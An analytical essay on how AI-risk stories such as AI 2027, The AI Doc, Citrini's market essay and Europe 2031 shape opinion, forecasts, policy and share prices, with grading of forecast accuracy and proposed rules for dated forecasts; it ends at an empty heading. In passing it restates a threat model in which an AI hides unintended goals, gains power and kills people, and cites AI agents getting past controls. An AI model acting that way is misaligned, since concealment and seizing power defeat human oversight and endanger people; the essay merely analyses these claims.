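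*The AI Doc*, a documentary released in March 2026, follows its director, Daniel Roher, as he interviews leading figures in AI while expecting a child. The film made $1,271,825 in American ticket sales over two weeks in 786 cinemas, according to The Numbers' *The AI Doc* (2026). At an assumed $12 a ticket, that is about 106,000 tickets, or roughly one for every 3,200 Americans. The average cinema sold fewer than 70 tickets over the three-day opening weekend. Home viewing, which began in April, would add to the total.

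The film therefore reached few people in cinemas, but it may have affected them a great deal. *The Day After* reached more than 80 million people without changing their policy views. The total change in opinion is the number of viewers multiplied by the average change per viewer, and ticket sales measure only the number of viewers. They also don't show the direction of the change, since viewers of *The Day After Tomorrow* ended up thinking extreme events were less likely.

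Data on how much the *AI 2027* video changed viewers' minds is missing, but it wouldn't be hard to collect. A researcher could pay 800 people to watch either the video or an unrelated one of the same length, then question them that day and a month later. Wilson paid online participants about 50 cents a minute. At that rate, 40 minutes each would cost around $17,000, not including the follow-up.

| Study | Design | Outcome measured | Result |
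|---|---|---|---|
| *The Day After*: Adams | Telephone interviews on the night, 510 before and 418 after | Policy views, likelihood of war | No change, but fewer people linked Reagan or Mondale with nuclear war |
| *The Day After*: Schofield and Pavelchak | Same people before and after, viewers and non-viewers | Attention, feelings, intentions | Many changes in both groups; viewers especially likely to intend to act |
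| *The Day After*: Nelson and Slem | 370 students before and after, viewers and non-viewers | Anxiety, arms-control views | Only viewers grew more anxious; arms-control views unchanged |
| *The Day After*: Miller and Quarles | 92 interviews before, 232 after | Importance of nuclear issues | Rose on one measure and not on another |
| *The Day After*: Steyaert | 63 students before and after, 316 others who hadn't watched | Attitudes to nuclear war | Non-viewers became more favourable; viewers did not |
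| *The Day After Tomorrow*: Leiserowitz | National survey, viewers and non-viewers | Concern about global warming | 83% of viewers concerned, 72% of non-viewers |
| *The Day After Tomorrow*: Lowe and colleagues | British cinema-goers before and after | Concern, likelihood of extreme events | Concern rose and perceived likelihood fell |
| AI headlines: Hoes and Gilardi | Three randomised experiments, 10,800 people | Capability, likelihood and impact of AI harms | Catastrophe seemed more within AI's capability; no consistent drop for present harms |
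| Harvard talk: Kestin and Soares | 89 attendees before and after, no comparison group | Probability of extinction or similar | Median from 50% to 70%, mean from 50.5% to 56.9% |
| AI news items: Georgiadis, in Otto | 500 people before and after, no comparison group | Probability of extinction | Mean from 13.5% to 20.3% |
| Four AI texts: Wilson | 100 people, random text, no untreated group | Self-reported change in concern | Story scored highest, but possibly by chance |
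| AI messages: Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 people choosing between messages | Relative appeal | Jobs and children highest, extinction lowest |
| Imagined AI crisis: *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* | 42 people, about half given the crisis at random | Chances of US–China cooperation | May have risen; very small sample |

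## Dating a forecast and keeping its record

None of those studies varied the date of the disaster. The date may be the detail that readers remember best, and *AI 2027* has one in its title.

A date gives critics something to check. A forecast that AI will automate its own research by the end of 2027 can turn out to be false, whereas nobody can disprove a forecast that it may do so one day. A near date might also make a warning feel more urgent, since people can leave a danger due in 2060 to some later government. But if 2028 arrives and nothing has happened, readers may dismiss the whole warning, even if the forecaster was wrong only about the speed.

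### Whether a near date worries people more

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the idea about urgency in March 2024. They randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to threaten jobs from software engineering to nursing, with a date of 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group got no date.

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that, of three texts giving different dates, only the one that gave 2060 significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found that date more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. The paper's abstract, in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), reports that the three texts together raised concern about unemployment. They did not change support for a universal basic income, job retraining or limits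 on automation.

This doesn't show that a distant date worries people more than a near one. One group can differ significantly from the comparison group while another just misses the threshold, even if the two barely differ from each other. With about 610 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations, so it may have missed a smaller effect of urgency. Menon and Zhang also didn't measure how credible people found each date, so their explanation is a guess. The texts were about jobs, and a date for a catastrophe might affect readers differently. So might a near date read in 2026, now that many people have used AI agents.

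Still, this experiment does not support moving a date closer to make readers worry, and doing so makes the forecast easier to prove wrong.

### The year in the title

AI 2027 took its date from the year that Kokotajlo and colleagues thought most likely, not from their median forecast. In November 2025, seven months after publication, they added a note to the top of the scenario to make this clear. The original version had put it in a footnote.

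AI 2027 has that year in its title partly because the scenario took so long to write. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had been 2027 since late 2022, and the team started its first draft in January 2024. (AGI here means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.) In February 2025, two months before publication, Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028. The team considered moving the whole story back a year, but decided that this would take too long and hardly change its implications. Lifland's median was already 2031, so when the scenario came out, both forecasters thought AGI would more likely than not arrive after 2027.

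Their medians then moved further into the future, as the AI Futures Project explains in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

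After the team published a new forecasting model on 31 December 2025, the Irish Examiner reported that Kokotajlo "has rolled back his timeline for AI doom". TechCentral.ie reported that the team now expected autonomous AI coding in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence in 2034.

The team objected that several such articles compared the old modal year with the new model's result when every input was set to its median, which is a different kind of number. The articles also attributed results from Lifland's inputs, which the model's website displayed by default, to Kokotajlo, who expected everything sooner. Some articles wrongly implied that the team had once been confident about 2027.

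The reporters were right that the forecast had moved later. Kokotajlo's median for AGI shifted by about two and a half years in nine months, a substantial change but much smaller than the seven years a reader might calculate from "2027" and "2034". A reporter on a deadline will compare the numbers that are easiest to find, and one of those was the year in the title. The team admitted that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new modal year very prominently, and it changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs.

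### How the grading works

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each measurable prediction a *pace*, where 1 means that events are moving as fast as in the story and 0.5 means half as fast.

The leading company's valuation is an easy example. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario appeared in April 2025. In the story, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached it in October. The rise took about six months instead of about two, so the real pace was roughly a third of the story's.

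The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real faults in software. The team predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction, reaching about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion.

The same measurement can also give a forecast two different scores, depending on which version of the forecast it is compared with. METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete, grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the forecasting team's 2025 model in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the faulty graph the team had used for publicity. The team published both figures, and anyone who had seen only the graph would reasonably use the lower one.

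Overall, the team put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. A plain average of all 15 predictions gives a more flattering 75%, but seven of them were about computing power. The team averaged the categories instead so that one subject wouldn't count for almost half the grade.

To turn the pace into a new date, divide the time that an event takes in the story by the pace:

$$t_{\text{real}} = \frac{t_{\text{story}}}{\text{pace}}$$

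The story's rapid takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication, and ends in late 2027. At 0.65 times the story's pace, the 21 months become 32, so the takeoff begins in December 2027 and ends in mid-2029. When the team also modeled slower growth in computing power and staff, the start moved to mid-2028 and the end to mid-2030.

This calculation assumes that the world is following the story's path and differs only in speed. Qualitative predictions test that assumption better, and most of them seemed on pace, though some were easy. The team acknowledged that one passage, on the written rules companies train their models to follow, described what was already happening when the scenario came out. Another qualitative prediction was wrong in a way that affects the plot. In the story, OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months, but the team judged the real lead among American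 companies to be zero to two months. This is the close race that Max Harms thought possible, and it leaves little time for the pause in the hopeful ending.

### A better grade in August

When Lifland and colleagues repeated the exercise in August 2026, they put the pace at 70–90%, or about 75%. Part of the improvement may have come from their decision to drop older predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, which removed the missed SWE-bench prediction from the count.

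Dropping old predictions makes sense for estimating how fast AI is moving now, but less sense for judging how good the forecasters are, because a wrong prediction is still part of their record a year later.

They were frank about newer errors, the biggest of which concerned how prominent AI would become in the public's mind. The survey they had chosen showed no increase. They wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. They may be right, but forecasters are more likely to find fault with a measure after it has contradicted their forecast. The story's chapter for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", was also mostly wrong. Beijing doesn't appear to have merged its AI projects or begun an all-out drive for chips. Nardo likewise found that Kokotajlo's 2021 story was more accurate about technology than about politics.

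### Comparisons from outside

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported how 421 other people had done at forecasting 2025. Their median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88% by the end of the year, and the result was about 81%, so the AI 2027 team wasn't alone in expecting too much. The 421 forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have $16 billion in combined annual revenue, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. They overestimated public concern, with a median forecast that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

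The comparison isn't very independent, because the AI Futures Project helped write up the results and half the forecasters expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. The results are better evidence of certain blind spots shared by people in AI circles than of unusual skill on the AI 2027 team.

An unaffiliated tracker covers 53 of the scenario's predictions. In 2026 it listed 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as too early to test. The success rate is therefore 51% across all 53 predictions, or 87% across the 31 with a clear status. Predictions about security and relations with the military tended to come true early, while those about AI's abilities ran late. The tracker's author wants to create a sense of urgency about AI safety and uses the team's own grading as one reference point, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement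 from an independent assessment would be.

### The forecasts shorten

By April 2026 the forecasts were moving back towards the year in the title of *AI 2027*. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought forward their medians for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AGI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

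Some of their reasons were measurements. METR had improved its test, and time horizons were still growing quickly with new models, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also thought an automated coder would need a time horizon of three years, but he lowered this to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. Requiring a time horizon a third as long removes $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ doublings, or about half a year at four months each. Impressions can be right, but a published revision should separate them from new data, as this one did.

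In August, three methods of forecasting when the automated coder would arrive gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as some reason for more confidence. But the forecasters had chosen the inputs for all three methods themselves, and admitted that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, which they changed again three months later.

### METR's estimate and the November forecast

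The biggest reason was a report on Anthropic by METR. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for 80% of the current acceleration.

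On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Until then Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues also calculated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. That put reality five months ahead of the AI 2027 story on this measure, which had been among the furthest behind in August.

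The calculation is sensitive to both of METR's numbers, the overall speed-up $S$ and the share $s$ of it that AI is responsible for. One simple way to work out AI's part is $S^{\,s}$, and $2^{0.8} \approx 1.7$ matches the forecasters' figure. METR's estimate of the overall speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from other companies.

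| Overall speed-up | Share due to AI | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.4 |
| 1.4 | 80% | 1.3 |
| 1.4 | 50% | 1.2 |

The 50% rows are there because of an objection about computing power. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, pointed to the computing power used for experiments. In the model he used, doubling research labour alone makes progress only about 46% faster ($2^{0.55} \approx 1.46$), and doubling the pace also requires twice the computing power for experiments. Tadepalli argued that Anthropic would have had good reason to expand both together, which would bring AI's share below 50%. AI may still have caused some of the growth indirectly, if Anthropic bought the extra computers because AI had made its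 researchers more productive. But growth that depends on buying computers is slower and easier to regulate than growth from AI alone.

Outsiders can't settle this because they can't see most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It added that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. The forecast that AI research will soon automate itself therefore rests heavily on METR's judgement, which readers can't check.

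The forecasters also had a reason to doubt the figure of 1.7. Even their most aggressive model, published less than three months earlier, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. A measurement that surprising could mean that the model was wrong, the measurement was wrong, or both, and they mostly blamed the model. They checked the new date against simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, but several of those also relied on data from Anthropic. They said they had published quickly because the subject was urgent, and that the modelling might contain errors.

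Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought the revision went in the right direction but somewhat too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He also thought people should have made much of this update months earlier, without waiting for METR. He advised against plans that need more time than 2027 allows or that fail if nothing decisive happens that year.

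Press coverage also reversed direction. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized METR's finding as development proceeding "around twice as quickly" as a year before. Ten months after the stories about a delay, Defense One ran Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) under a headline reporting that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

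### A good record and an untested ending

If the November forecast is right and a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the team will deserve a lot of credit for predicting it in 2025, when most people thought the idea absurd. But its arrival would not show that AI will kill everyone in 2030.

AI 2027's two endings share every event until the committee votes in late 2027, so the graded predictions for 2025 and 2026 are equally probable under either ending. The likelihood ratio $P(E \mid \text{race}) / P(E \mid \text{slowdown})$ is therefore 1, and no number of correctly predicted test scores can favour one ending over the other. They can only make it more likely that the world reaches a decision like the committee's.

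The forecast of catastrophe depends on further claims: that the AI develops goals its makers didn't intend, that it hides them, that people keep giving it power, and that it then has the ability and a reason to kill. The Hugging Face break-in is some evidence about AI agents getting past controls, but nobody has graded the other claims, because the forecast dates haven't arrived. Lifland and colleagues believe that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. That may well be true, but their record of forecasting revenue and coding test results is little evidence for it.

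The same separation applies if the dates are wrong. If no superhuman AI researcher arrives by 2029, the team will have been wrong about speed, but the argument that such a system would be dangerous will be no weaker. A sceptic can fairly reply that advocates then shouldn't treat accurate dates as evidence for the scenario's ending.

### Do false alarms weaken later warnings?

The best evidence comes from weather warnings, and it is mixed. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share went with 12–29% more deaths. This is a correlation, but deaths are a much better measure than survey answers.

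Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) found that false alarms were much less of a problem with hurricanes. In the summer of 1996, officials in South Carolina ordered people to leave the coast twice within two months, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. The first false alarm had little influence on whether residents left the second time.

In a laboratory experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), people used overnight forecasts to decide whether to salt a town's roads against ice. They were less inclined to follow advice that had often been wrong, although a slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Telling people the probability of freezing helped them make better decisions. This last finding may be the most useful to a writer publishing a dated forecast, who can always state a probability even though no forecaster can guarantee fewer false alarms.

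People also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that the public's definitions varied widely for tornadoes. AI 2027 had a similar problem in January 2026, when readers learned that the forecast had failed almost two years before its date.

None of this transfers neatly to AI. People who live in tornado country hear many warnings and find out within an hour whether each was right, whereas a reader may see only one or two AI scenarios and wait years for the result. AI warnings are also often meant to prevent what they predict, which a tornado warning can't do. If governments paused development in 2027 and nothing went wrong, one side would call the warning a false alarm and the other would call it a success. No published experiment seems to have tested whether an AI forecast that missed its date makes people distrust the next one. Researchers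 could run a simple one by telling half the participants about a failed forecast, then showing everyone the same new warning.

### Rules for dates, revisions and grades

1. Print the probability beside the date, including on the cover and in the press release. If the date is the modal year, say so there, and give an early and a late date as well. Lifland's median for an automated coder in August 2026 was January 2030, but he gave a 10% chance to its arriving after October 2070, which the median alone conceals.
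2. Don't force a median on an event that may never happen. A note to Ruth Pell's story might read, with invented numbers: "We give a 5% chance that AI agents will black out several regions at once by the end of 2030, and 15% by the end of 2035. If it happens, 2031 is the likeliest year."
3. Define the milestone and keep the definition. An automated coder, a superhuman AI researcher and a superintelligence can be years apart, and a reader who sees three dates for three milestones will think that the forecaster has changed their mind twice.
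4. Say in advance what would suspend the forecast. The AI 2027 team decided only in August 2026 that all its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible; before that, its authors had been making different assumptions. "No substantial slowdown" also needs a definition, such as a pause of at least six months at the leading companies, or almost any delay could excuse a miss.
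5. Publish revisions on a regular schedule, whichever way they go. Put the old and new figures in one table, using the same person's estimate and the same statistic, and give the reasons for each change.
6. Grade each prediction when it falls due and never remove the grade. If recent predictions are a better guide to the current pace, report them separately. Ask someone who disagrees with the story to grade the unclear cases.
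7. Keep separate scores for what AI can do, what governments and the public do, how AI systems behave when nobody is directing them, and how much harm they cause. Leave the untested categories in the table with a blank beside them.

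## Judging what officials and markets do with a story

Checking whether a film or forecast changed a president's decision is much harder than checking a forecast's date, which anyone can do once the date has passed. Researchers can't randomly assign some presidents to watch a film and compare them with others who didn't. They usually have a single case to study, along with the account of an aide or author who is sure that the film mattered.

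### Four questions to ask

1. What did the person say or do about the story at the time? A diary entry from the same day is better evidence than an anecdote told to a reporter months later.
2. What was already under way? Look for earlier drafts, committees and warnings.
3. What followed? The best evidence is a chain of steps, such as a question, a memo and a meeting, that leads from the story to the decision.
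4. What would have happened without the story?

The last question has no certain answer, but rough numbers help. Let $p_0$ be the chance of the decision without the story and $p_1$ the chance with it. If the story could only have made the decision likelier, and the decision then happened, the chance that it depended on the story is

$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}.$$

If a film raised the chance of a policy that was later adopted from 80% to 90%, there is only an 11% chance that the policy depended on it. If the film raised the chance from 10% to 50%, the figure is 80%. The inputs are guesses, but anyone who claims influence this way has to say how likely the decision was beforehand, which anecdotes nearly always leave out. A story may also change a decision's timing or details without being necessary for it.

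### Reagan and *WarGames*

In the film *WarGames*, a teenager breaks into the computer of the North American air defence command and nearly starts a world war, thinking he is playing a game. According to *Dark Territory*, by the journalist Fred Kaplan, President Reagan watched the film and four days later interrupted a meeting about missiles to describe the plot to his advisers and sixteen members of Congress. He then asked General John Vessey, the top military officer, whether it could really happen.

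The earlier events in this timeline come mostly from an internal history of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, released by the National Archives.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1967 | Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, warns that an intruder in one part of a shared network could roam through the rest |
| 1972 | Testers at a distant terminal seize control of a Defense Intelligence Agency system |
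| January 1981 | The Defense Department sets up a Computer Security Center |
| 4 June 1983 | Reagan watches *WarGames* |
| 8 June 1983 | Reagan asks Vessey his question |
| A week later | Vessey answers that "the problem is much worse than you think" |
| 17 September 1984 | Reagan signs a directive, NSDD-145, on the security of government computers and communications |
| 1987 | Congress takes much of the new authority away from the NSA |

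There is good evidence that the film caused the question. Kaplan says the question set off fifteen months of memos, studies and meetings that ended in the directive, but others were already pushing for similar changes. The directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), continues work begun under President Carter and replaces his directive. The NSA history attributes the new directive to a group of White House security staff and to worries about Soviet eavesdropping. According to an NSA memo quoted in *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a page by the privacy group EPIC, the agency "engineered" the directive.

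Officials' accounts of causes can be wrong too. The NSA history lists the exposure of the Walker spy ring among the reasons for the directive, but Reagan signed the directive in 1984 and the ring wasn't exposed until 1985. Some directive on computer security was probably coming anyway, but the film may have led to it sooner and made it easier for officials to get the president's attention.

*WarGames* was better grounded than most disaster films. Its writers had asked Ware whether a military computer would accept a call from an outside telephone line, and he told them that officers left lines open so they could work from home at weekends. When Vessey looked into the plot, he found it realistic.

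*WarGames* showed a weakness but not who should fix it. The NSA already had an answer. Congress objected because the directive put an intelligence agency in charge of protecting civilian government computers. Lawmakers also used the film themselves. According to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018), they watched clips of it at hearings on an anti-hacking law.

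### Reagan and *The Day After*

Craig (2023) makes a much bigger claim about *The Day After*, arguing that the film helped turn Reagan from confrontation with the Soviet Union towards arms control. Craig, who has written a book making this case, presents the film as one of several influences that autumn. The film could also have affected a president differently from the public, whose policy views it left largely unchanged.

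Reagan watched the film at Camp David six weeks before the broadcast. In his *Diary Entry* for 10 October 1983, he called it "very effective" and said it had left him "greatly depressed". This is excellent evidence that the film moved him. But the lesson he wrote down was that America must do all it could to have a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war, which a supporter of his arms build-up would have fully agreed with.

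His plans for the broadcast support the same conclusion. On 18 November Reagan wrote that the film was "anti-nuke" propaganda, and that the administration would "take it over" and say it showed why existing policy should continue. Secretary of State George Shultz was to appear on ABC right after the broadcast. The same entry describes a sobering briefing on plans for nuclear war, which Craig treats as part of the turn. Reagan had asked for that planning in October 1981, two years before he saw the film.

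The entry also mentions setting up channels to the Soviets, whom Reagan now thought "paranoid about being attacked". This is closer to a change of approach, but another likely cause is Moscow's alarm at Able Archer, a NATO exercise that month. According to papers published by the National Security Archive, Reagan's national security adviser later recalled that the Soviet reaction was on the president's mind as he travelled through Asia from 8 to 14 November. Two days after returning, Reagan and Shultz discussed direct contact with the Soviets.

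The political scientist Beth Fischer places the reversal between a harsh speech by the deputy secretary of state on 31 October 1983 and Reagan's conciliatory one on 16 January 1984. She attributes it to the combined effect of the film, the briefing, the Soviet shooting down of a Korean airliner and the scare over the exercise. An essay from the Hoover Institution disputes that there was any reversal. It argues that Reagan had planned for years to negotiate once America was stronger, and notes that he began the January speech by announcing that strength had returned.

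The harsh speech came three weeks after Reagan watched the film, so the film alone hadn't changed the government's public line by then. American missiles also went to Europe as planned. The treaty that removed them came in 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in Moscow, and the historian Lawrence Wittner notes that people still disagree about whether the American build-up produced it. The film probably strengthened Reagan's existing horror of nuclear war. To credit it with the treaty, one would have to imagine that autumn without the film but with all its other events, then guess how the next four years would have gone.

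### Biden and the Entity

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine in the opening minutes, one weekend at Camp David. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and said that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned" about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. The headline of Modern Diplomacy's *White House says ‘Mission* (2023) said that the film had increased Biden's concerns.

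Reed's remark is weak evidence that the film had a large effect, because it was a conditional joke told to reporters while the White House was promoting the order. The dates also suggest the effect was not large. On 21 July, when seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* said that the administration was already developing an executive order, and the film had opened only nine days earlier. According to The Independent, Biden also discussed AI at two meetings with his science advisers and two with his cabinet.

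The film may have made him more impatient, or given him an example to use in conversation. Nobody has pointed to a clause of the order that would be different without the film.

### Vance and *AI 2027*

In May 2025, Vice President Vance told the *New York Times* that he had read *AI 2027*, as Pearl recounts. The scenario was seven weeks old. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that almost a million people had visited its website in the first few weeks and 166,000 had watched one long interview with two of its authors. The team also gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. Vance's statement is better evidence of the scenario's reach among officials than the website traffic is.

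The fact that an official read and remembers a story is little evidence that it influenced him, since he may disagree with it. In the same interview, Vance said he didn't know whether the United States could pause AI development if it became dangerous, because China might not pause too. He could have taken this from the scenario, in which a committee faces that choice, but politicians in Washington had been making the same argument for years. By September 2026 he was publicly dismissing the fear of an AI that seizes nuclear weapons.

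### Citrini and the share prices

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written with Alap Shah. The essay is written as a memo from June 2028. In the scenario, as Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) summarises it, AI becomes good enough to replace white-collar workers, who then earn and spend less. Well-paid people struggle to pay their mortgages, which threatens a $13 trillion market, and private lending funds begin to falter. Unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 38% (Lichtenberg, 2026).

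Share prices fell the next day. DePorre (2026), in *'Global Intelligence Crisis' Takes the Market Down*, called the essay the primary reason, although its authors had stated clearly that it was not a prediction. The investing blog post *This Citrini Research Article Is Driving the Market Sell Off* (Kelvin Learns Investing, 2026) listed ServiceNow, Salesforce, DoorDash, Visa and Mastercard among the companies hit, but acknowledged that many people blamed tariff threats instead. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) more cautiously described the dip as perhaps the first "partly caused" by self-published fiction, and noted that fears about AI had set off several other selloffs in the past year.

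The timing fits, but a fall on Monday after an essay on Sunday would also fit the tariffs. Economists have a standard way to separate such causes, called an *event study*. They work out how far a share would normally have moved given the whole market's movement that day, and subtract it:

$$\text{unexplained return} = R - \beta R_m$$

Here $R$ is the share's return, $R_m$ is the market's, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the share usually follows the market. Suppose a payments company has a $\beta$ of 1.2, the market falls 1% and the share falls 5%. The unexplained part is $-5 + 1.2 = -3.8$ points. That could still be the tariffs, so the next step is to compare companies the essay named with similar ones it didn't. If the named companies fell 3.8 points more than expected and their unnamed competitors fell 3, the essay's mention of a company explains less than one point. (It might also have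 dragged down the competitors, so this is a lower estimate.)

Even a large effect wouldn't prove that traders believed the story. A trader who thinks an essay is nonsense will still sell if they expect other people to sell. The price also doesn't show whether AI will cause mass unemployment, since professional investors had no more evidence on Monday than on Friday, only a clearer picture of one way it could happen.

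Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the episode with Orson Welles's 1938 radio play of *The War of the Worlds*, which he says sent thousands of Americans into a panic. The comparison is more apt than it looks, because people have exaggerated the play's influence too. The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argued in 2013 that newspapers had greatly inflated the panic. In a telephone survey of 5,000 households on the night of the broadcast, only about 2% said they were listening to the play.

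Other readers disputed the essay, including Citadel Securities, one of the largest trading firms, which published a rebuttal within days. But Fortune (2026) reported that experts had warned that panics set off by unverified stories could themselves slow economic growth, so a story about a crash can help cause a small one.

### *Europe 2031* in Brussels

*Europe 2031* appeared in June 2026. Schaefer (2026), in *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, says it follows an official at the European Commission who can't get her superiors to take AI seriously and a European founder who moves to Silicon Valley and gets rich. Europe starts 16 gigawatts behind the United States in computing capacity and ends more than 200 behind. In 2031 three European leaders hand over control of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make advanced chips, after the US vice president telephones them and threatens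 to cut off their access to American computing power if they refuse.

Like Citrini, the team says its story is not a prediction. A co-author's post on the newsletter dadalogue calls it "an exercise in disciplined imagination", meant to make the consequences of inaction concrete. But the team makes real recommendations, including removing rules that slow the construction of data centres and working with companies such as Amazon and Microsoft to build American-owned ones in Europe.

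Members of the European Parliament read the story. Pearl, citing the *Guardian*, adds that it contributed to discussion of European technological independence around the G7 talks and informed unofficial British-German diplomatic talks. It is unusual for a story only a few days old to reach officials so directly, but neither Pearl nor Schaefer identifies a decision that changed.

Another event might also explain the excitement. Two days after publication, the US government demanded that Anthropic stop foreigners from using its latest Fable model. In the scenario, Europe does not lose access to leading models until 2029. European politicians would have talked about dependence on America that week even without the story, but it gave them a ready description of where that dependence might lead. Daan Juijn, one of the people behind the scenario, told Schaefer that it "plays into an existing sentiment"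 about Brussels.

Critics objected more to the remedy than to the danger. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe thought that paying for data centres with American partners would give Europe a false sense of security, and preferred to build on Europe's strengths in chip-making equipment. Juijn replied that few European firms can build at that scale, and that in the worst case Europe could cut the power to American data centres on its territory. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute called the portrayal of officials as naive unfair, and officials who recognise themselves in it have a reason to reject the rest of the story.

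### Stories of a race

A story can also push readers towards the thing it warns against. Suppose a government scores the possible outcomes of AI development like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Rival races | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| We race | −5 | 2 |
| We hold back | −10 | 5 |

If $p$ is the chance that the rival races, racing is the better choice when $5p > 3(1-p)$, or when $p$ is above 37.5%. A government that initially puts $p$ at 30% would hold back, but it would race if a vivid story about a determined rival raised its estimate to 50%.

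But *AI 2027* also claims that a race ends with the AI in control. A reader who accepts this might change the −5 to −12, and then holding back is better whatever the rival does. The same story can therefore encourage caution or haste, depending on whether the reader believes in the disloyal AI as firmly as in the foreign competitor, which is easier to believe in. Vance's worry about China is consistent with accepting only the part about the competitor, though he may have had that worry before reading the story.

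*Europe 2031* recommends that Europe compete. It argues that Europe can make AI safer only if it builds leading models itself, but Schaefer notes that this argument is in the FAQ. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute thought that copying the American approach would be unsafe. An official who reads the story but not the FAQ will learn that Europe is losing, but very little about why competing successfully might be dangerous.

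Oldenburg and Papyshev argue more generally that stories that present AI's path as inevitable narrow the range of policies people consider. They cite an earlier study of Chinese, American, French and German policy documents, all of which described AI as inevitable and disruptive. Their own evidence is the wording of three manifestos, which gives some reason to suspect that such stories influence policy but doesn't trace any law back to one.

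### Warnings that sell

Citrini's essay frightened investors with a scenario in which AI agents can do the work of expensive professionals. A manager with a large payroll could read the same scenario as a reason to buy those agents.

Writers may also have money at stake. The Europe 2031 website says its contributors include investors in leading European AI companies, which could gain from the public spending the scenario recommends. These contributors took part in a personal capacity and disclosed their investments, and they may sincerely believe in what they invest in. But readers should know about the investments before they reach the last chapter. If a story could move share prices, its writer should also disclose any bets on the companies it names.

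### Stories in the training data

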